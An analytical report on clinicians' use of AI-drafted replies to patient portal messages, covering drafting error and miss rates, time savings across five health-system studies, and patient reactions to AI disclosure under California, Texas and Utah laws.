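Combining the draft error rate with the miss rate helps estimate whether drafts increase or reduce the number of errors clinicians send. Suppose clinicians start a share *u* of their replies from a draft. A share *e* of those drafts contain an error, and clinicians miss a share *m* of the erroneous ones. The miss rate *m* excludes drafts that clinicians ignore, since those never reach the patient. Clinicians write the remaining replies themselves, with an error rate of *h*.

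The share of all replies sent with an error is then

*u·e·m* + (1 − *u*)·*h*

Without drafts, the error rate would be *h*. Drafting therefore reduces errors only if *u·e·m* is smaller than *u·h*, or equivalently, if *e·m* is smaller than *h*. The use rate, *u*, affects the size of the effect but not whether it is good or bad.

As an illustration, suppose 7% of drafts contain an error, as in the Boston study of GPT-4's replies to simulated cancer patients, and reviewers miss 67% of those errors, as in Biro and colleagues' study. If clinicians send 10,000 replies a month and start 20% of them from a draft, 140 of those 2,000 drafts would contain an error. Reviewers would miss about 94, so errors would reach patients in 4.7% of the replies that started from a draft and about 0.9% of all replies.

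Whether that is an improvement depends on how often clinicians make comparable errors in replies they write alone, which none of these studies measured. The table shows the result for four possible error rates.

| Error rate of clinicians' own replies (*h*) | Errors per 10,000 replies without drafts | Errors per 10,000 replies with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 174 |
| 2% | 200 | 254 |
| 4.7% | 470 | 470 |
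| 10% | 1,000 | 894 |

These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast. The 7% refers to drafts that physicians thought could severely harm cancer patients, while the 67% refers to planted errors in primary care, one of which was a misspelled drug name. Nobody has measured both rates for the same drafts and reviewers.

The 7% error rate also covers all drafts, and clinicians probably choose the better ones. In the Stanford data, the drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.65 across all 1,570 drafts. If dangerous errors fell in the same proportion, *e* would be about 2.9% and *e·m* about 2%. Drafting would then break even at a much lower *h*.

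But clinicians may be better at avoiding conspicuous errors than dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues found that incomplete answers, another patient's data and the wrong name in the greeting were all less common in the drafts that clinicians used. Failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in those drafts, and missing instructions about what to do if symptoms got worse were 0.4 points more common.

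Chen and colleagues had predicted this, and it is what one would expect if omissions are hard to notice. But the evidence is weak. The automated checker found only 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used, so a rise of 1.1 points is one or two drafts at most. The 8-point drop in incomplete answers is more convincing than any of the increases.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a good draft worse. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, warns that physician supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy. Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed humans, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. If reviewers introduced errors into 1% of the correct drafts they used, the error rate for replies based on drafts would rise from 4.7% to 5.6%.

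Drafts may also improve or worsen the replies that clinicians write without them. *h* could therefore change after a health system installs the tool, and comparing drafted with undrafted replies in the same clinic would not reveal the change.

The formula helps with one worry about automation complacency, that better drafts could be more dangerous because reviewers would stop checking them. If 3% of the drafts clinicians use contain an error, at most 3% of the resulting replies will contain an error from the draft, even if nobody checks the drafts. That is lower than the 4.7% in the example. A more accurate tool can still lead to more errors in total if clinicians use it much more often, but some of those drafts would replace replies in which clinicians would have made their own errors.

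### Evidence from replies that patients received

The studies of live use described so far provide little evidence about errors that reached patients. The Stanford study comes closest, but Chen and colleagues looked for errors in the drafts, not in the replies clinicians sent. A clinician might have corrected a missed escalation before sending the reply, or phoned the patient. Reviewers therefore had a chance to catch the 0.27 errors per used draft, but the study doesn't report how many they caught.

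Researchers have mostly measured things other than whether clinicians catch errors. Edit distance and message length were common metrics in the 35 studies of AI-drafted replies that Guo and colleagues reviewed. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*, which covers a recent study at Columbia University, discusses response times and after-hours work but mentions no measure of errors or harm. These measures of time and text are easy to extract from system logs, but to find errors in sent replies, a clinician has to read each one alongside the chart.

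Research on harm is limited in pharmacy as well. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a scoping review of pharmacy practice, found 196 papers that discussed the risk of direct harm to patients from inaccurate AI output. Those that mentioned the risk of hallucinations, or invented statements, mostly did so in passing and did not examine the possible consequences for patients.

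Incident reports and malpractice claims are unlikely to give a reliable count of the drafting errors that reviewers miss. An error appears in them as a drafting error only if somebody notices it, connects it to an injury, and knows that the reply began as a draft. The reviewer who missed the error is in a poor position to report it. A patient who breaks a hip might blame age or a new drug, and might not know that software was involved. A small number of reports could therefore mean either that drafts rarely cause harm or that people rarely trace the harm to them.

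Most errors that reach patients probably cause no injury. A pharmacist may catch a misspelled drug name, and a patient who still feels dizzy may write again or call. The 94 errors per 10,000 replies in the earlier example would therefore probably injure fewer than 94 patients. But some errors leave little time for correction. If a reply mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, a parent who believes it may wait at home for hours while the child gets worse.

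Bitterman, a researcher on the Boston study, told TechTarget that clinicians could miss harmful errors as they come to rely more on language models. A safety check in the first months of a pilot, when reviewers are still suspicious of the software, could therefore give a lower miss rate than the same check two years later.

A study of sent replies would be feasible but laborious. If clinicians made errors in 2% of the replies they wrote alone and 4.7% of those they based on drafts, researchers would need to check about 700 replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But clinicians choose when to use a draft, and may do so mainly for simple messages, which would make drafting look safer than it is.

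Researchers could avoid this bias by switching the tool on for a random half of messages and comparing all the replies in each half. But if clinicians used 20% of the drafts, the overall error rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.5%. Detecting that difference would require about 12,000 replies in each half. At two minutes per reply, checking all 24,000 would take clinicians 800 hours.

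## What drafts do to clinicians' time and wording

An AI draft saves time only if a clinician can read and correct it faster than they could write a reply, and careful checking reduces the saving. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians at a Dutch hospital who kept a substantial part of a draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. In the amlodipine case, that 14-second difference would hardly be enough time to find the heart clinic's letter, and not enough to read it.

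This affects who should be responsible for errors. If a health system buys the tool to save time and schedules clinicians as though it does, it relies on them to review drafts quickly. A clinician who checks a reply properly before sending it loses the time the draft saved. If drafts saved several minutes each, clinicians could check them properly and still save time.

### Five studies of real inboxes

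The table compares five studies in which clinicians used Epic's software with OpenAI's models to answer real patients. The Stanford researchers compared a five-week pilot with the five weeks before it. A UC San Diego team used a randomized waiting list, so some physicians received the tool later than others. Mandal and colleagues (2025) analyzed system logs from NYU Langone Health in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. NYU Langone has drafted replies with a private version of GPT-4 since 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI on par with humans in drafting MyChart messages, study finds*. The other two are a pilot in 13 outpatient specialties and the Dutch study, from University Medical Center Groningen.

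| Site and dates | Model | Participants | Use rate | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | GPT-4 | 162 clinicians | 20% of replies with a draft available (average of clinicians' rates) | No significant change per reply | Task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 |
| UC San Diego, 2023 | GPT-4 | 52 primary care physicians | Not reported | Longer reading, no significant change in reply time | Not measured |
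| NYU Langone, October 2023–August 2024 | GPT-4 | 75 health professionals | 19.4% of cases in which a draft was shown | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 from scratch | Slightly more inbox actions per message |
| 13-specialty pilot, August 2023–July 2024 | GPT-4 | 323 clinicians and support staff | 38% of drafts, on average | 13 seconds shorter with a draft | Not measured |
| Groningen, March–June 2024 | GPT-4 | 100 clinicians | 58% of replies | Median of 153 seconds when clinicians kept draft text, 157 from a blank page (not significant) | Not measured |

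The largest saving in the table is 24 seconds per reply, at NYU. In the 13-specialty pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. Checking the chart properly might take two minutes, which is longer than any of these savings.

### Why use rates differ so much

The Dutch use rate of 58% counts every reply that clinicians clicked to start from the draft (529 of 919), including some where they then deleted most of it. Using BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that only 227 replies, or 25% of the total, matched at least a tenth of the draft. That share is much closer to the figures from Stanford and NYU.

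But the 25% may be too low. The other 302 replies had a median overlap of 58% with the draft by a second measure, ROUGE-1, compared with 16% for replies that began from a blank page. Many of these clinicians probably used some of the draft.

The 20% usage rate from Stanford is the mean of each clinician's own rate, so a pharmacist who saw 17 drafts counts as much as a nurse who saw 190. Pooling all the drafts instead gives a rate of about 14%, since clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts out of 59.4 available.

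Reports also confuse the share of clinicians who use drafts with the share of drafts used. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* says that about a fifth of providers at NYU chose to start from the draft. But NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* says that providers did so in 19.4% of the cases in which a draft was shown. If a fifth of clinicians relied on every draft, those clinicians would be at much greater risk of complacency than clinicians would be if most of them used a draft occasionally.

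Some of the variation in how often clinicians use drafts is real. At Stanford, primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and other advanced practitioners in the same clinics used 15%. In Groningen, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, although all specialties had the same prompts. In those prompts, the hospital told the model not to give medical advice, to comply with European device rules. A draft that avoids medical advice may be adequate for a question about an appointment but of little use for one about chemotherapy.

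Better prompts can also raise the rate at which clinicians use drafts. At NYU, this rate rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the prompts, with the clearest gains among physicians.

### Why drafts look faster when clinicians choose them

Clinicians decide when to use a draft, which can make drafts seem to save more time than they do. Suppose an inbox contains 50 simple messages that take one minute each to answer and 50 complicated ones that take five minutes each, with or without a draft. Clinicians use drafts for 30 of the simple messages and 5 of the complicated ones. Replies based on drafts would average about 1.6 minutes and the others about 3.8 minutes, even though the drafts saved no time.

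The time savings at NYU and in the 13-specialty pilot come from comparing replies that used a draft with replies that didn't, so some or all of the savings could reflect clinicians' choices about when to use a draft. The Stanford and UC San Diego teams instead examined what happened to clinicians' replies once the tool was available, whether or not the clinicians used it, and neither team found a significant saving.

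The Stanford study could easily have missed a small saving, though. A saving of 24 seconds on a fifth of replies would lower the average by only about 5 seconds. The researchers measured an average increase of 12 seconds, but times varied so much between clinicians that the result is compatible with anything from a saving of about 6 seconds to an increase of about 29 seconds.

Comparing only the replies also leaves out the time clinicians spend on drafts for messages that get no reply. The NYU system drafted a response to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 200 of them get a reply, and clinicians start from the draft in 39 of those. At 24 seconds saved per draft used, the total saving is about 16 minutes. Glancing at each of the other 800 messages' drafts for just over one second would cancel that saving.

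The NYU researchers estimated that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, according to TechTarget. A message that takes 20 seconds to read would take 47 seconds with its draft. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs how often clinicians read drafts they did not use, so the total added time is uncertain. The Dutch data suggest that drafts clinicians do use add reading time. Clinicians who kept draft text took a median of 53 seconds from last opening the message to starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. The extra reading canceled out most of the time saved on writing.

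### Turnaround times and evening work at Columbia

A much larger study, published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, examined how long patients waited for a reply at Columbia University Irving Medical Center. It covered 983,154 first responses by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025, according to *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026). Columbia introduced Epic's drafting tool organization-wide in December 2024.

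Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports that turnaround time was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool but 8.6% longer overall after the medical center introduced it. TechTarget reports the same figures. The paper's headline about faster replies and its summary's mention of longer turnaround after adoption are therefore both correct.

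The average wait can rise even if replies based on drafts arrive sooner than the rest. In a hypothetical clinic where patients waited an average of 10 hours before the tool arrived, an 8.6% increase would bring the average to about 10.9 hours. If clinicians then used drafts for 20% of replies, and those replies arrived 29.5% sooner than the rest, patients would wait about 8.1 hours for them and 11.5 hours for the others. Clinicians might have used drafts mainly for messages they would have answered quickly anyway. They might also have put off messages whose drafts needed a lot of work, or simply had more messages to answer by 2025.

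The 8.6% figure is more useful to a health system deciding whether to install the tool because it includes the replies for which clinicians ignored the draft. But it doesn't prove that the tool caused the delay. Turnaround also differs from working time, since a reply that takes two minutes to write may reach the patient two days after she asked.

The study found no meaningful reduction in after-hours work, with an overall change of 0.61 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Yesil reports that using a draft lowered the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points when patients asked about test results during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points when messages arrived outside clinic hours.

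One possible explanation is that a ready-made draft makes it easier to answer from home. The woman who wrote about her dizziness at nine in the evening might then hear back that night instead of the next morning. That would help her if the reply were right, but her physician would be reviewing it at the end of a long day. However, the after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours, and the study didn't measure the replies' accuracy.

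### Less effort without less time

In the Stanford pilot, clinicians' scores for work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, alongside the drop in task load. On average, clinicians also agreed that the drafts saved time, although the logs showed no saving. Editing may take less mental effort than writing a reply from scratch.

The survey evidence is limited because only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both questionnaires and there was no comparison group. Clinicians who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, and five weeks is short enough that the tool's novelty could have affected their answers.

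Even if the relief is real, it could be good or bad for patients. A physician who spends less effort on phrasing has more left for checking the chart. But physicians would also spend less effort if they thought less about each message, and a questionnaire about tiredness can't show which of these happened.

The type of edit also affects the workload. In Poursoltan's study, messages about clinical interpretation took physicians the most time each. But Xi reports that frequent edits about scheduling took the most time in total. For example, if physicians spend three minutes on each of 20 clinical edits and one minute on each of 100 scheduling edits, the clinical edits take an hour and the scheduling edits take an hour and 40 minutes.

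A health system could reduce the scheduling edits by giving the tool accurate information about appointments and clinic procedures. Individual physicians usually can't do that, and each has to keep correcting the same kind of mistake. With fewer scheduling edits to make, they could spend more time on clinical edits, which matter more for safety.

### Longer replies and borrowed words

Drafts make replies longer. In Groningen, replies that kept draft text had a median of 54 words, against 34 for replies written from scratch. The drafts used for those replies had a median of 53 words, so clinicians who kept a draft mostly kept its length. The UC San Diego team also found longer replies after physicians received the tool, and the Boston oncologists' edited replies were nearly as long as GPT-4's drafts.

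Some of the added text is probably useful explanation that a busy clinician wouldn't have typed, and some is courtesy or repetition. In comments on the Stanford pilot, clinicians complained about length far more often than they praised it. One said the draft reply to a refill request was almost a whole letter, when a short sentence would have done. Length also makes drafts riskier, because there are more statements to check and an important instruction is easier to miss.

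Opinions on tone are more divided. Guo and colleagues found several studies in which AI-generated replies were rated as more empathetic than clinicians' own. But in the NYU study described by Becker's Hospital Review, 16 primary care physicians rated 344 pairs of replies without knowing which were AI-generated, and their scores for the two kinds didn't differ significantly on tone, accuracy or completeness. In the Stanford comments, 10 remarks about tone were positive and 14 were negative, including a complaint that the drafts sounded robotic.

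Staff preferences also vary by job. According to NYU Tandon, physicians were more likely to use concise, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warmer ones. A single prompt for a shared inbox will therefore suit some of its users badly.

Clinicians sometimes add the warmth themselves. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print an exchange about a stool test after a norovirus infection. The draft said that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended waiting that long. The clinician followed the draft's outline but began with sympathy, confirmed the three weeks, advised waiting four, and explained what would happen if the result was high. Supporters of human review would hope to see this kind of editing.

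Most replies that kept draft text probably changed it less, since their median ROUGE-1 overlap with the draft was 86%. The patient reads such a reply as her physician's own words, although software chose most of them. He is no less legally responsible for the reply, because he approved it, but its wording is poor evidence of what he thought about her problem. A sympathetic sentence might reflect his concern, or he might just have left it in.

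When clinicians started from a blank page, their replies had a median overlap of only 16% with the AI draft, and any two replies to the same question will share some words. So clinicians who rejected a draft don't seem to have copied much of its text. They may still have been anchored to its ideas and reworded them, which a measure of overlap wouldn't detect.

### Nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions

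Live studies can't easily separate the effect of a draft from the clinician's decision to use it. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment, run with GPT-4o in June and July 2025, in which nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Two other doctors rated each of the 432 answers without being told how it had been produced.

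| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing was much faster on average, but only because doctors left about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Editing a draft took them almost exactly as long as writing an answer themselves. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is enough to read a short paragraph but not to look anything up, so saving time conflicted with checking.

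Doctors most often edited the drafts by deleting redundant detail. Across the two editing modes, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 such deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, and 9 changes of wording or structure. Two doctors corrected a draft's claim that surgeons don't put a needle into the eye during cataract surgery. Another draft included an instruction to fast for six hours before surgery, which is unnecessary under local anesthesia. Doctors also replaced prices in dollars with rupees and added advice for local conditions, such as avoiding dust.

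Physicians nearly always deleted closing advice to consult a doctor. That makes sense when a doctor is already answering, but it could be risky if they also cut warnings about when to seek urgent care. When trimming a long draft, a physician has to distinguish routine disclaimers from instructions the patient may need.

Each editing mode produced its own mistakes. Direct editing left grammatical errors, punctuation errors or informal phrasing in nine answers, often because new sentences didn't fit the surrounding text. When doctors gave instructions instead, the model failed to follow them correctly in five cases. It deleted the second sentence of one answer when asked to remove the third, and removed two sentences too many from another. The software highlighted each change, which helped doctors notice these errors. Without highlighting, they could easily have missed a deleted warning.

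Doctors also left in advice they disagreed with. One surgeon tells his patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he didn't correct a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". If most surgeons at a hospital did the same, one week would become the hospital's usual advice without anyone deciding on it. Another surgeon pointed out that a hospital may want all its doctors to give the same instructions. That is reasonable, but someone should then choose the instructions deliberately. The health system would be at least partly responsible for a bad default, because no single surgeon would see how widely it had spread.

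Answers from both editing modes received higher ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers written from scratch. Under the earlier formula, this suggests that drafting can reduce errors even when review is light, provided the drafts are good enough. There is little other evidence on how edited drafts compare with clinicians' unaided answers.

But the conditions suited the model. The questions were general, and no patient had a chart, so a draft couldn't leave out a recent letter or another doctor's prescription. The doctors' own answers were only about 15 words long, and raters may have judged some of them unsafe because they left things out. Doctors answering real patients under their own names might have written more. Raters could also often have guessed from the length which answers were AI-assisted.

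Doctors found writing from scratch the most demanding and giving the AI instructions the least, even though instructions took the longest when a draft needed changes. They spent some of that time learning an unfamiliar method. Three doctors did one session on their phones, against the researchers' directions, and all three preferred giving instructions because moving a cursor through text on a small screen was awkward. Clinicians who answer messages from home may face the same problem, and might leave a small error alone because it is tedious to fix.

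### Why clinicians ignore most drafts

Clinicians at Stanford and NYU ignored about four in five drafts. An optimistic interpretation is that they read the drafts and rejected the bad ones. Stanford's later study supports this, since the drafts clinicians used had fewer errors than those they ignored. Clinicians at NYU also used drafts more often after the team improved the prompts, which suggests that they respond to quality.

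A less favorable interpretation is that the tool gives clinicians more to read for little benefit, and many stop paying attention to it. The NYU system drafted replies to messages that clinicians never answered, so those drafts would have gone unused regardless of their quality. A physician who only wants to write "Yes, I'll send the refill" also has little reason to edit a long letter. Clinicians at NYU preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative, but such a draft can still miss a dangerous symptom.

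Clinicians may use few drafts because they review them carefully and reject most, or because they ignore them without reading. Careful review means reading most of the drafts, which reduces any time saved. Ignoring drafts avoids that reading time, but then the low use rate isn't evidence of careful review. Researchers could learn more about which is happening by tracking where clinicians look on the screen, or by checking whether they reject wrong drafts more often than correct ones of the same length and tone.

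On current evidence, the second interpretation probably explains more of the unused drafts. Use varies widely by job and specialty even where everyone has the same tool, which suggests use depends heavily on whether a draft fits the kind of reply someone needs to write. The clearest signs that clinicians screen out faulty drafts also involve visible faults, such as incomplete answers or the wrong name, rather than the most dangerous ones.

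Managers who see a low use rate may want to raise it by requiring clinicians to start from the draft. That would take away clinicians' option to ignore the draft, which keeps many poor drafts from reaching patients. Managers who impose this rule should share responsibility for the errors that follow.

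## What patients are told and what they want

When the physician sends the reply about amlodipine, his patient sees his name and no mention of software. One view is that this is honest because he read and approved the text and is professionally responsible for it, so the reply is as much his own as a letter that an assistant typed. The other view is that she should know a model wrote most of it, because she will take the reply as evidence of what her physician thinks about her dizziness.

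A patient is unlikely to work out on her own that AI drafted a reply. Hu and colleagues describe a survey in which 392 laypeople correctly told AI replies from human ones about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In Yan's pilot, patient advisers could not tell the difference for 76% of messages. Whether a patient finds out therefore depends mostly on her health system's policy and her state's law.

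### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a column in the Journal of Medical Regulation. It applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health. The law doesn't require a notice on messages about scheduling, billing or other clerical matters.

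*California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, a statute reproduced in AGORA, requires clinical messages produced by generative AI to say so and to give clear instructions for reaching a human. The statement that AI produced the message must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout a continuous online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

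Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. This exemption covers the normal use of Epic's tool, so the physician could shorten the greeting, send the rest of the amlodipine draft unchanged, and have no duty under AB 3030 to mention the software. But California does not license medical assistants, so a reply about symptoms that only an assistant had reviewed would still need the notice.

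An earlier version of the bill was aimed at drafted replies. It required a notice on the output of tools that "generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The bill's author argued that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with", according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). By late June 2024, an amendment had exempted reviewed messages. The board's analysis lists that amendment but also describes a different rule, apparently left over from an earlier version. Under that rule, the notice on a reviewed message would say that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it. Such a notice would have been accurate for most drafted replies, but the enacted law doesn't require it.

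The exemption gives health systems a good reason to have a licensed person read each draft. But it rests on the presumption that the review happened and worked. The statute doesn't define "reviewed" or set a minimum time, so a ten-second skim seems to qualify just as a ten-minute check of the chart does. All the faulty replies that physicians sent in Biro's simulation would probably have been exempt.

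The law is also hard to enforce against a clinician who sends a draft without reading it. That reply legally needs a notice, but only the clinician knows the draft went unread. If the notice is missing, the patient can't distinguish the reply from one her physician wrote or thoroughly checked. She therefore has no reason to complain, and the Medical Board expected to enforce the law mainly by handling complaints.

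AB 1979, a California bill that was still pending in May 2026, would address the quality of review more directly. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), clinics would have to ensure that a licensed professional exercises "independent professional judgment" when approving a clinical decision based on AI output. The bill counts educating patients about their health problems as a clinical decision, so it would probably cover the amlodipine reply. Violations could bring civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. But if a physician read the draft before forming his own view, a regulator would struggle to prove that his judgment wasn't independent. The bill also doesn't address what clinicians tell patients about drafts, and the board notes that California's Medical Practice Act doesn't require physicians to tell patients about their use of AI.

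### Different rules in Texas and Utah

Since January 1, 2026, Texas law has required practitioners to give patients conspicuous written notice when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment, according to the law firm Akerman. Another law firm, AGG, reports in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* that an earlier Texas law already required practitioners to review AI-generated records. A Texas physician who checks a draft carefully may therefore still owe the patient a notice if the draft counts as AI use in treatment. That category excludes directions to the parking garage but plausibly includes advice to stay on a blood-pressure drug.

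The usefulness of the Texas notice depends on when patients get it. Akerman says it is due before or at the time of the interaction, while AGG says it is due when care is first provided. If a form at the first visit is enough, a patient could sign it among a dozen others and get an AI-drafted reply two years later that doesn't remind her of the notice.

Utah physicians must prominently disclose when a patient is having a "high-risk" interaction with generative AI, according to an AMA brief on state laws. The rule would clearly cover a chatbot that gives medical advice. A clinic could argue that it doesn't cover a reviewed AI-drafted reply, because the patient reading it is interacting with her physician.

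Other new laws cover different uses of AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. The Rhode Island rule does not itself entitle patients to know when AI drafted the answer to their question.

### How patients rate replies with and without a notice

The best evidence on how patients react to a notice comes from a survey experiment reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 2,511 members of a volunteer advisory panel at Duke University Health System in late 2023, and 1,455 responded. Participants read invented exchanges about a refill, a drug's side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies,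 and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians then changed minimally. The researchers told participants that the author was human, told them it was AI, or gave them no information about the author. They assigned these labels independently of the real author, so some were false.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies than for the physicians'. They rated how cared for they felt 0.43 points higher. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Of the participants, 78% were satisfied with replies labeled as AI, 82% with those labeled as human, and 81% with unlabeled ones.

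The AI's text therefore raised scores by more than twice as much as the AI label lowered them. The researchers found no significant interaction between text and label, so adding the two effects suggests that an AI reply labeled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labeled as human. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, said that disclosure "won't alienate patients" (Healio, *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages*, 2025).

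That conclusion is reasonable for patients like the respondents, but people who volunteer to advise a health system may trust it more than others do. Respondents had a median age of 57, and about 80% of those who gave their education had a college degree. None of them were waiting for news about their own scan. The evidence that patients prefer AI text is also limited, because it comes from only six replies, two for each topic, and the AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Physicians had checked those replies for accuracy, so the ratings can't show how patients would react to a notice on a reply that seemed wrong.

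Cavalier and colleagues then asked participants to rank five possible notices, and 893 did. The favorite, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was also the shortest, and Duke planned to adopt it. The notice fairly describes a reply that the physician largely rewrote, but "written by Dr. T." is misleading if he changed only the greeting. A health system that picks the most popular notice may pick the one that reveals least about who wrote the message.

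### What patients say they want

In 2026, researchers interviewed 40 patients at an academic medical center for a study in JAMA Network Open. Almost all of them insisted that a clinician review AI-drafted messages before sending them, and most wanted to be told when AI had drafted one, according to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. They had no clear preference about how this disclosure was worded or when it was made. Many saw portal messages as a practical way to get an answer and thought AI drafts could help busy clinicians reply sooner.

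Patients were more cautious about AI drafts when results were worrying. Many expected more care and reassurance in messages about uncertain or frightening news, and some wanted the clinician to write those messages personally or talk face to face.

Forty interviews at one center can reveal reasons that a survey would miss, but they can't show what share of all patients hold each view. Patients at a rural clinic with a three-day wait for replies might accept less review for faster replies. The interviews also recorded how people expected to feel, so they only weakly support TechTarget's statement that AI could draft messages without damaging the patient-provider relationship.

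TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports a newer survey of 1,185 patients. For medical questions, such as a new symptom, 63.1% would wait for a health professional rather than get a faster AI reply. For logistical questions, such as scheduling and refills, 57.4% preferred the faster AI reply. These questions compared an AI's answer with a clinician's, and a reviewed draft is something in between. In mental health care, 50.2% were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed, and 44.3% with AI alone. That difference is surprisingly small if patients value review as highly as the interviews suggest.

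The Duke experiment also seems to conflict with this caution about clinical topics. An AI label did not lower satisfaction significantly more for the possible cancer than for the refill. Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Another possibility is that people want a human to write bad news when they imagine it in advance, but judge an actual reply mostly by whether it is clear and kind. The experiment is a poor test of this explanation because people reading about an invented tumor aren't afraid.

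### Arguments about disclosure

Cavalier and colleagues favor disclosure even though it slightly lowers satisfaction. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including its source, and that hiding the software would widen an existing imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. Physicians have long used templates and assistants without mentioning them, and a skeptic could cite this against disclosure. The precedent is more convincing for a standard reminder to fast before a blood test than for a reply in which a model has selected the advice for one patient's dizziness, since the Boston study found that drafts influence which advice physicians give.

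A notice attached to a reply comes too late for consent, because the software has already processed the patient's message and parts of her chart. To get consent, the health system has to ask patients earlier and offer replies written without AI to those who refuse. Cavalier and colleagues discuss the more modest option of letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI use. They consider this ethically reasonable but difficult in practice.

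Opponents of disclosure worry that it will weaken trust. A notice could make a patient discount sympathy that her physician meant, and in one small study in the Hu review, five volunteers rated replies labeled as human as more empathetic than those labeled as a chatbot's. But withholding the notice could also weaken trust. Duke participants rated unlabeled replies about the same as those labeled as human, perhaps because, as Cavalier and colleagues suggest, people assume a human author unless told otherwise. A patient who later learns that AI drafted a reply may start to doubt every message she has received, including those her physician wrote himself. None of these studies measured that reaction, but it seems a greater danger to trust than a drop of about a tenth of a point in satisfaction.

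Disclosure might also help patients catch errors. The woman with the dizziness knows that she takes a diuretic and that she nearly fell on the stairs, both of which the draft left out. She has little reason to mention the diuretic if she assumes that her physician considered her whole chart, but if she knows that software drafted the reply from part of her record, she might write back and ask whether he saw the heart clinic's letter.

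A general notice probably wouldn't prompt that question, because it gives her no idea what might be missing. A notice listing the medicines used for the draft would be far more useful, because she could see that the diuretic was absent. The Duke experiment measured satisfaction, not whether people noticed mistakes, so the safety benefit of either kind of notice is unknown.

Another objection to longer notices is that patients won't read them. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare disclosure will mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. If the same sentence appears at the top of every message, even attentive patients will soon skip it. A health system could reduce this problem by including the notice only in clinical replies that kept a substantial part of an AI draft.

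A notice can still help a patient who didn't read it at first. If the woman breaks her hip, she or her lawyer can look back at the message, learn that it began as an AI draft, and ask for the original. A note in the chart could serve the same purpose, but only for a patient who knows to ask for it. *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, from the state's association of family physicians (TAFP), advises practices to document AI's role fully when they use it in clinical decisions.

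The most serious objection to telling patients that AI helped write a reply is that the notice could shift the duty to check it onto them. Suppose a patient writes to her physician about dizziness, receives a reply with such a notice, and later falls. The defense might argue that she should have questioned the reply because she knew AI had helped with it. Where a jury can reduce damages for a patient's share of the fault, she could receive less money. The argument should carry little weight, because she wrote to her physician for help with a symptom she couldn't judge herself, and the notice doesn't give her the medical training to judge it.

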